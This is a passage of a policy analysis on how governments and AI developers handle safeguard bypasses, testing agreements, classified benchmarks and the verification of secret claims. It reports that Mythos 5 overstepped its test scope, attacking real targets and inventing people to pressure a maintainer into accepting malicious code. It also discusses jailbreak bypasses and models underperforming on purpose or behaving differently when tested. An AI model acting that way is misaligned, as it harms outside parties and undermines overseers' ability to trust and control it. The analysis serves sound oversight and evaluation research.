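Even under the broad reading, the VEP would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026. Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic about its bypass promptly, so Anthropic already knew about it and the finding didn't qualify. The process also covers only whether to disclose a flaw, and the board has no power to order a product offline or to check such an order. The charter might have applied if officials had a separate bypass that they never described to Anthropic.

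### Why a state might keep a bypass

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2017 charter came out, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape detection (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017)). An intelligence agency could make a similar case for keeping a safeguard bypass secret. If a hostile group used an AI agent to sort its email, for example, a bypass might get the agent to hand over the messages. An agency might also know that a hacking group relies on a certain bypass and prefer to watch the group rather than prompt a repair that would alert it.

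A government might also want to use a commercial model's full abilities without asking the developer. The two can disagree about what a model should do, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in their contract dispute over military uses. But using a bypass to get around the developer's refusal would be risky, because the developer can monitor requests and may notice.

These benefits are likely to be short-lived for a hosted model, whereas a flaw in old industrial equipment can stay useful for years because its owners rarely update it. The developer can change a classifier at any time and may notice the agency's activity in its records. Other people may find the bypass soon, as UK AISI and, reportedly, several companies did with Fable 5. The charter's questions therefore favour telling the developer about most serious bypasses, since others are likely to find them and the developer can protect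 every user quickly.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the developer is hostile or controlled by a hostile government. Telling the developer about a bypass would improve a rival's product and might reveal what US agencies can do. But if American companies also use the model, keeping the bypass secret leaves them exposed, and the board would have to weigh their safety against the bypass's intelligence value.

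### The British process and the case for reform

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. It also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board and then to a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC, GCHQ's cyber defence arm. GCHQ reviews kept flaws at least once a year. As in the United States, the vendor has no seat on these bodies, and some flaws are exempt, including some that a partner country has already assessed.

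The main difference is that Britain has an outside check. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, oversees how GCHQ runs the process. The commissioner has no use for the flaws and can check whether officials followed their own rules. Secrecy rules still apply, so vendors don't learn about flaws that are kept secret. In the United States, the board's members all come from the executive branch, and even those who argue for disclosure answer to the same president as those who want to use the flaw.

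In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and banning nondisclosure agreements with people who sell flaws. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have written the review board into law, but Congress didn't pass it. Only the reporting duty is now in law, so a president can change everything else as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

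Defenders of secrecy have reasonable objections to some of these proposals. If agencies had to disclose every flaw, they would lose tools they use against spies and terrorists, while other governments kept theirs. Hacking one suspect's phone may also be better for everyone else than forcing companies to weaken encryption. A ban on nondisclosure agreements could send sellers to less scrupulous buyers. A fixed deadline might force an agency to disclose a flaw during an important operation.

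None of this justifies the current lack of outside review. An inspector general with the right clearance could read the board's files, check that agencies submit everything they should, and publish how many flaws they kept secret, without describing any of them. An enemy that already assumes the United States keeps some flaws secret would learn little from that number. Outsiders could also use it to test the claim that the government discloses 90% of the flaws it reviews, which they can't do now.

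The case for deadlines is stronger for model bypasses than for flaws in ordinary software. The VEP's yearly review may make sense for a flaw that is hard for others to find, but a year is far too long for a bypass that another tester could find in hours and the developer could fix in weeks. An agency that wants to keep a bypass secret should have to justify it again every few weeks, and tell the developer immediately if anyone else starts using it.

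## What do testing agreements with government AI institutes settle, and what do they leave open?

CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British testing bodies, can examine unreleased models because developers agree to let them. Their agreements settle who may test a model, at what stage, and with which safeguards switched off. The public terms don't cover what happens when testers and a developer disagree about a result, or when someone outside the agreement makes a serious finding, as Amazon did in June 2026.

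### The agreements from 2024 to May 2026

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. That August the American institute announced its first developer agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

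The American body was then called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records what two parties intend to do without binding them as firmly as a contract.

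UK AISI has its own arrangements with developers. It described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as voluntary collaboration, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, four of the largest Western developers were therefore working with both the US and UK governments.

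### Which terms are public

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main US terms. CAISI may evaluate a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which show testers what the underlying model can do and so how much harm a complete bypass could cause. Testers also need the version that customers get to learn how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

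Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. They regularly give feedback through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The announcement doesn't make clear whether developers see this feedback, but it lists "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, which would be difficult if developers heard nothing.

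The agreements also support testing in classified environments. An agency could, for example, test a model against a copy of a secret network. If the agency classified the results, the developer might learn that its model had failed without learning how.

The announcement does not mention a way to settle disputes, a deadline for reporting or fixing a flaw, a right to publish, or who owns the findings. The agreements may cover some of these points, but outsiders can't tell. Ownership could matter a great deal, because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That probably includes a finding by CAISI's own staff about a company's product, so a clause guaranteeing the developer a copy of every finding about its model would protect it better than a general statement about ownership, although the copy might still go only to employees with clearances.

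Private reviewers already publish such terms. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from the report itself and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. For a separate METR investigation of incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems, Anthropic announced an initial term of eight weeks and said its employees could share confidential information with the investigators. Readers can use these terms to judge how independent each review was, but the CAISI announcement gives too little information for a similar judgement.

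### What the tests have found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It averaged about two a month from the first agreements in August 2024. The announcement doesn't list the models or say how many flaws testers found and developers fixed, so readers can't judge from the total how useful the tests were.

The clearest evidence that such tests improve products is still OpenAI's response in 2025. It fixed the two flaws CAISI found within one business day and acted on more than a dozen findings from UK AISI. These figures cover only OpenAI, although UK AISI was also working with Anthropic. The one-day repair is a poor guide to how fast a developer can block a bypass, because the flaws CAISI found were close to ordinary software problems, whereas a new safety classifier needs training and testing.

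In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. These results appear more serious than the narrow bypass Amazon reported two months later, but there is no public sign that the US government restricted GPT-5.5. Officials said in June that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so they may have cared more about how powerful a model was than about how broad the bypass was.

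As CNAS notes, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed the bypass that UK AISI had built within hours and extended within days. The company therefore released the model knowing that government testers had got past its safeguards. Nothing in the public terms of either institute's agreements would have prevented the release. UK AISI's testers are highly skilled, so an ordinary criminal would need longer than they did.

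### Why earlier testing did not prevent the June dispute

Anthropic says that before the dispute it had spent ten weeks working with several government offices, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, on the approach behind Executive Order 14409, the 2 June order on AI security. The US government had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the dispute still began within days of the release.

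The tests had no public pass mark, which is part of the explanation. If testers bypass a model's safeguards within hours, an official can conclude that the safeguards failed, while the developer can point out that testers eventually bypass every model's safeguards. Both can accept the result and still disagree about whether to release the model. The lack of a pass mark also explains how Anthropic could believe that officials had accepted the release date while officials felt free to object three days after launch.

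Amazon took its finding to the White House and the Treasury, although NIST's announcement describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. No public evidence shows that CAISI reproduced the bypass before the order went out. CAISI had access to Anthropic's models and had agreements with the company's main American rivals, so it could have given Amazon's tasks to several models and measured the capability gain itself. A result from CAISI would have been harder for either side to dismiss than Anthropic's later comparison.

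Such a test takes perhaps a few days if the developers cooperate. Officials who expected a worse bypass at any moment might not have been willing to wait. Testing the model also couldn't have shown whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, as was reportedly suspected. Investigating that required account records and intelligence.

The working relationship may still have shortened the dispute, because CAISI's tests let the Commerce Department check the repair without relying on Anthropic's word.

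### Anthropic's four promises

When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic published four commitments to the US government:

1. Before it broadly releases a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
2. It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share any new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order created.
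3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Much of the first promise extends what Anthropic was already doing. The second could have made the most difference in June, since Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic about the bypass promptly. If Anthropic had passed the report on itself, officials could have received it together with the company's assessment. But the promise covers only "significant" bypasses, and Anthropic considered this one minor, so it could have withheld the report without breaking the promise. A promise to forward every credible report from an outside tester, however severe the company thought the bypass was, would close this gap.

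The computing power in the third promise would make tests more informative. UK AISI has found that a model can solve harder tasks when testers let it use more computing power, so an agency with a small budget may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. But accepting the computing power would also make the testers rely on the company they are testing.

None of Anthropic's promises includes a deadline or a number. This matters because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. The Commerce Department can therefore decide for itself whether Anthropic notified it "quickly". Anthropic wrote that rules of this kind should become strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such regulation would at least give the company written criteria to argue from.

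### Two analyses of one failed test

Later that summer, a British test of Mythos 5 went wrong. The model's safety classifiers were switched off, so the resulting finding concerned the model's own behaviour rather than a bypass. The case is still a well-documented example of a government institute and a developer examining the same sensitive evidence.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which models had to complete tasks such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and, as a trusted testing partner, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to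 a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

UK AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. In its report, published on 4 August, the institute acknowledged that it had set up some tasks so badly that the model wrongly concluded no permitted solution existed, and that it had no system for monitoring the runs live. UK AISI also said these errors didn't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had the correct instructions.

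Anthropic's first statement on the incident, which appears in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on the need to discuss how to evaluate AI agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed this incident and the company's earlier ones to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

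The two organisations then agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group would see versions without the sensitive details. The organisations discussed their findings as they worked, and each published its own analysis on 23 October, 87 days after the alarm. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Anthropic and the UK AISI agreed on what had happened and that it was serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count as the institute, nine runs out of 43, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company called the behaviour severe. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two used different methods but both found that Mythos 5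 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models misbehaved far less. Their agreement on these points is therefore more persuasive than if one had simply endorsed the other's report.

UK AISI's experiments also support Anthropic's diagnosis of motivated reasoning, meaning that the model found excuses to continue with its plan. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model from just before it submitted the malicious code, in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every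 sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models did better. In UK AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while three later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. UK AISI replied that the newer models may have been more cautious because they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs.

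The published evidence doesn't settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues, who are government researchers, acknowledge that they lack information about how the developers trained the models. Anthropic has that information for its own models. In June, it was the developer that couldn't examine the government's evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation, so UK AISI's caution is reasonable until a more realistic test can distinguish between the two explanations.

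This was an easier case than Fable 5. The transcripts were sensitive, but there is no public sign that anyone classified them, and UK AISI was not trying to take a model off the market. Each organisation had also made mistakes that the other could have exposed. Even so, their method would have suited Amazon's report. A few people from Anthropic and CAISI could have studied the full document, and each organisation could have published its conclusions without describing the technique. The public could then have compared the government's technical account with Anthropic's.

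### Voluntary access and CAISI's place in the Commerce Department

The institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. UK AISI has evaluated several, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For closed models, the institutes depend on the developer for early access, versions without safeguards, and the model's full reasoning.

A developer can withhold access before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. UK AISI's October analysis includes results for Mythos 5.1 with its cyber classifiers off, so Anthropic must have provided access later. Tests after release can still lead to repairs, but by then customers are already using the model.

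An institute that relies on goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news, though UK AISI has not hesitated in its recent work. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that an OpenAI model the institute had tested before release misbehaved more often than its predecessors. Outsiders can't know whether the institute has withheld other unfavourable results, because the public terms don't specify when it may publish.

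A further problem is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export control bureau handled the restrictions on Fable 5. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is giving evidence to a department that can restrict the model. CAISI and the bureau both answer to Secretary Lutnick, and according to NIST's announcement, CAISI renegotiated its agreements to reflect his directives. CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days, according to Axios. A cautious company might share as little as it can, which would make the tests worse for everyone.

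Having the testers in the same department has advantages. They can reach the decision-maker quickly, and the secretary may trust them more than an outside body. They also seem able to draw conclusions that are awkward for their superiors, if Anthropic has accurately reported their praise for the original safeguards. If CAISI published its technical conclusions under its own name, as UK AISI does, developers and the public could see whether an order from the department matched what its testers had found.

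## What follows when the government's test and threshold are classified?

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed US agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks to examine it before release. Developers have no right to see the test or the threshold, so they may be unable to tell whether a result is correct. The administration has since added a voluntary accord, a demand for incident reports and deadlines for hiring auditors, but none includes a published way for a developer to dispute a finding.

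### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score models. Because this one measures capabilities, a high score is not evidence of a safeguard bypass, but it can affect how seriously officials take a bypass, as the abilities of Mythos did in June.

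The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, that word refers to setting the threshold, and the order does not expressly name who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes the director to have the final say on designation too. It considers it significant that the order gives the role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

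The duty to consult may be a weak check. In November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would also run the National Cyber Director's office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head. The NSA director would then consult the official who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies.

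Agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives no criteria for what is appropriate, no deadline for sharing and no named official to decide. An assessment could also contain only a verdict, without the tasks, score or threshold.

Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Ordinary customers may wait longer. Developers can also ask whether an unfinished model would be covered, and help the government choose the partners.

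Section 3 may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. If the NSA ran a bad test or shared nothing about it, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order, though it might have other grounds for going to court.

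### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework for how developers and the government would work together. Officials said on 3 August that they had finished it on time. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and threshold are classified but the framework is not. The White House withheld the framework anyway, and an official said there was no obligation to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

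OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the finished version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and some other leading developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three sources who said only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mix of officials, not a single agency, will review it. During the review,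 the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees may have limited access to it.

Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine safeguards close to the ones customers will get, but it leaves little time for repairs. Anthropic took almost three weeks to repair Fable 5, so a bypass found late in a 30-day review could easily delay a launch.

Smaller developers object that their largest competitors have read the rules and they haven't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, which could spare their developers some work. But some of those developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.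 The apparent exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accept that officials may have to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were already facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

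Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had managed voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). It isn't clear how these reviews relate to the NSA's test. The public has also lost a source of comparison, because CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) has stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office.

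### The clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order created Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that Anthropic later promised to join. The White House launched it on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CyberScoop reported at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving intelligence on flaws.

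One of Gold Eagle's tasks is to confirm reported flaws, a step that was missing from the public record in June. But the order limits this task to "software vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention bypasses of a model's safeguards. Officials could extend the work to bypasses, though they would need to win companies' trust first. Ropes & Gray warns that opponents in a lawsuit might subpoena what a company had shared, and advises companies to check that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects them. A developer might therefore hesitate to report its own model's weaknesses in detail.

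### The accord, the reporting demand and the auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

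The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Clayton, oversees the next steps. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group commissioned a study of three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force could recommend a procedure for disputed findings under that heading, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

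The government made its firmest public demand so far on 9 October. Anthropic had just told the government that its models had misused official websites during testing, in one case by submitting 20 visa applications to the State Department. The task force's leaders said in a statement to Axios that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The statement cites no statute, and Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that it didn't make penalties or enforcement clear. It also doesn't define an incident, so a developer can't be sure whether a reported bypass counts if nobody has used it to cause harm. Officials did not promise in return to tell a developer what they find in its model.

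On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

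Of these measures, the audits could help a developer most in a dispute. In June, Anthropic had to rely on its own comparison of models and on an expert it had chosen after the order arrived. An auditor's record of how the safeguards performed, made before a dispute, would be harder to dismiss. But the company hires the auditor, and officials have not promised to consider the auditor's conclusions. An auditor without access to the classified test also can't determine whether the government scored it correctly.

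### Reasons to keep a test secret

Developers who know the tasks in a test can train their models for them, usually to raise the score. Here a low score spares a developer the review, so a company could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving it just as good at similar ones, and the NSA would then clear a dangerous model.

The tasks may also reveal what the government can do and where it is weak. A realistic hacking test might use software flaws that agencies have kept secret, or a copy of a government network. Attackers could practise on the tasks, and a foreign intelligence service could study the threshold to learn which abilities the NSA fears.

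These are good reasons for hiding the tasks, but they apply less to the threshold. A developer that knows the pass mark but not the tasks can't easily prepare for them, although it could train a model to underperform whenever the model recognises a hacking test. None of these reasons justifies withholding the procedure, such as who reviews a result and how long a developer has to respond.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. When researchers publish a benchmark, other people run it and report broken tasks. The NSA's experts can look for errors in its test, but even skilled testers miss some, as UK AISI did in its July hacking exercise. Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA's criteria also don't go through the usual stage in which an agency publishes a draft standard and takes comments.

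### A faulty task in a hidden test

Suppose the classified test has 40 hacking tasks, and the NSA designates any model that solves at least 60% of them. A developer's model solves 24, which is exactly 60%. But in one of those 24 tasks, the testers accidentally left an administrator's password in a file the model could read. The model logged in without breaking in, so the task didn't measure its hacking ability. Without that task, the model has solved 23 out of 39, or 59%, which is below the threshold.

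Whether the developer can discover the mistake depends on what officials share:

| What officials share | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|
| Only that the model is covered | Nothing about the mistake |
| The score and the threshold | One task decided the result, so a recheck is worthwhile |
| A general description of each task solved | The model solved a type of task it usually fails |
| The record of the model's actions on the faulty task | The model found the password in a file |

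The full record is the most useful but also the most likely to expose secrets. The score and threshold would at least let the developer ask for a recheck, and the NSA's staff could look for the fault themselves.

A single run can be misleading even if every task works. If a model has a 55% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, and the results are independent, it has about a 32% chance of solving 24 or more and crossing the threshold, even though its average score is below it. A developer therefore needs to know how many times the NSA ran the test and how it combined the results.

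Faulty tasks can also make a dangerous model appear safe. If a test server crashes whenever a model attacks it correctly, a capable model gets no credit and may score below the threshold. Its developer has little reason to contest an error that spares it a review, so an appeals process for developers would probably miss it. The NSA would need someone independent of both sides to check the tasks.

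The order allows officials to share more than a verdict. They could publish the number of tasks, the skills they cover and the number of runs without revealing the tasks themselves. The phrase "as appropriate" is also broad enough to let the NSA give a developer its model's score and, where secrecy rules permit, the record of a disputed task.

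## How can a secret claim be checked without handing over the evidence?

A developer that receives only a verdict from the NSA or a verbal warning about a bypass must decide how far to trust the officials who gave it. Several methods let the developer check part of the claim while the government keeps the technique secret. A written summary is easy to produce but proves almost nothing, while a mathematical proof of one well-known software flaw took about 37 hours of computing. Developers and government bodies have tried some of these methods on AI models.

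### Summaries and cleared staff

A releasable summary of a classified report proves only that an agency will put its claim in writing. In June 2026, officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, which Anthropic said described a request to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. A developer with only that description could try similar requests, but the results wouldn't settle the claim, because the officials' version might work even if the developer's attempts failed, and a successful attempt might be a different bypass.

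A summary is more useful if it tells the developer what to block. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation is about building nuclear weapons rather than, for example, nuclear medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company, and Anthropic used it to build a safety classifier.

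The two sides also had to check the classifier without exposing nuclear secrets or customers' conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the classifier had labelled them as expected. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, so the artificial prompts were easier to classify than real conversations. The exchange showed that the classifier followed the NNSA's list, but Anthropic couldn't tell from the list whether the NNSA had judged the danger correctly.

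If the developer employs people with security clearances, officials can show them the technique for bypassing the safeguards. Those employees can reproduce the bypass, try it on other models and question how serious it is. But they can't describe it to colleagues without clearances, who may be the ones who train the classifiers. Managers would have to act on the word of a few employees who couldn't explain their reasons. Courts face a similar problem when they rely on lawyers with clearances. Clearing someone can take months, so the company needs cleared staff before a dispute begins.

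### Joint tests and third parties

In a joint test, the developer brings its model to a closed facility and the government brings its technique. Everyone in the room can see whether the technique works, and can repeat or vary it. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-known example. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

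A joint test can mislead if the copy of the model in the facility lacks the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that protect the public version. A technique that succeeds there may fail against the product customers use, so both sides need to record which version they tested and which safeguards were switched on. If the agency classifies the results, the developer can't cite them in public.

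A trusted third party, such as a national laboratory, an auditor with clearances or another government's agency, can examine the evidence and give the developer only its conclusion. How reliable that conclusion is depends on the examiner's skill and independence. Sharing the evidence with another organisation also increases the risk that it leaks.

### A secret finding that a second government confirmed

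In December 2026 a British agency vouched for a secret American finding about encryption. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It gave no details of the discoveries, but urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

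The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". He declined to name the affected algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

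On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Whitehouse's confirmation carries some weight because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, whose codebreakers can judge a mathematical argument for themselves. But it isn't clear whether they reproduced the attack or only read the American account, and the two countries' agencies work closely together. The companies' separate discoveries are further evidence, though their statement leaves open whether they found the same weaknesses. Both companies have also brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away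 to the first half of 2027, which they would have little reason to do if they doubted the findings.

Outsiders still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Both governments said there was no immediate threat to the public. The NSA told some operators to hurry, but the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

This case differs from the Fable 5 dispute because the companies had the evidence and only the public lacked it. The claim was also easier for a third party to check, because once the NCSC had the mathematics, it could study the weakness without anyone's permission. Checking a bypass of a hosted model requires access to the model.

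### Fixing a claim in time with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to find a second file that matches it. Someone who publishes a hash therefore commits to a file without showing it. If they release the file later, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

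In April 2026, Anthropic published 15 hashes of reports and working demonstrations of flaws that Mythos Preview had found in other organisations' software (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). It promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The paper acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files "could be empty".

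An agency could also abuse the method by committing to several contradictory reports and later releasing only the one that proves right. To prevent this, the agency would have to register every commitment and open all of them on a set date, if only to a cleared inspector. If a file is short or predictable, outsiders can work out its contents by hashing guesses until one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

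In June, officials could have read out the hash of the report behind their order. A match with the hash of Anthropic's copy would have shown that both sides had the same file. A mismatch would have proved little, because saving a document again can change its hash.

The Commerce Department could also have published a hash of its own risk evaluation on the day of the order. When Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on such an evaluation, a cleared inspector could have checked that officials had written it before they acted and hadn't changed it since.

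### The problem of the developer's logs

To show that a bypass works on a hosted model, someone has to run it on the developer's servers, which receive the prompts in readable form. If officials tried a secret bypass on the public version of Fable 5, Anthropic would have a record of the technique for 30 days, though the company might not know where to look.

An agency that wants the developer to repair the flaw may not mind showing it the test prompts. But the prompts could reveal a classified fact, as a realistic question about a nuclear weapon might, or point to the source of the technique. Testers may also want to reuse the prompts to check a repair, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who has seen a test could train a model to pass it. This can also happen by accident if logged prompts end up in training data.

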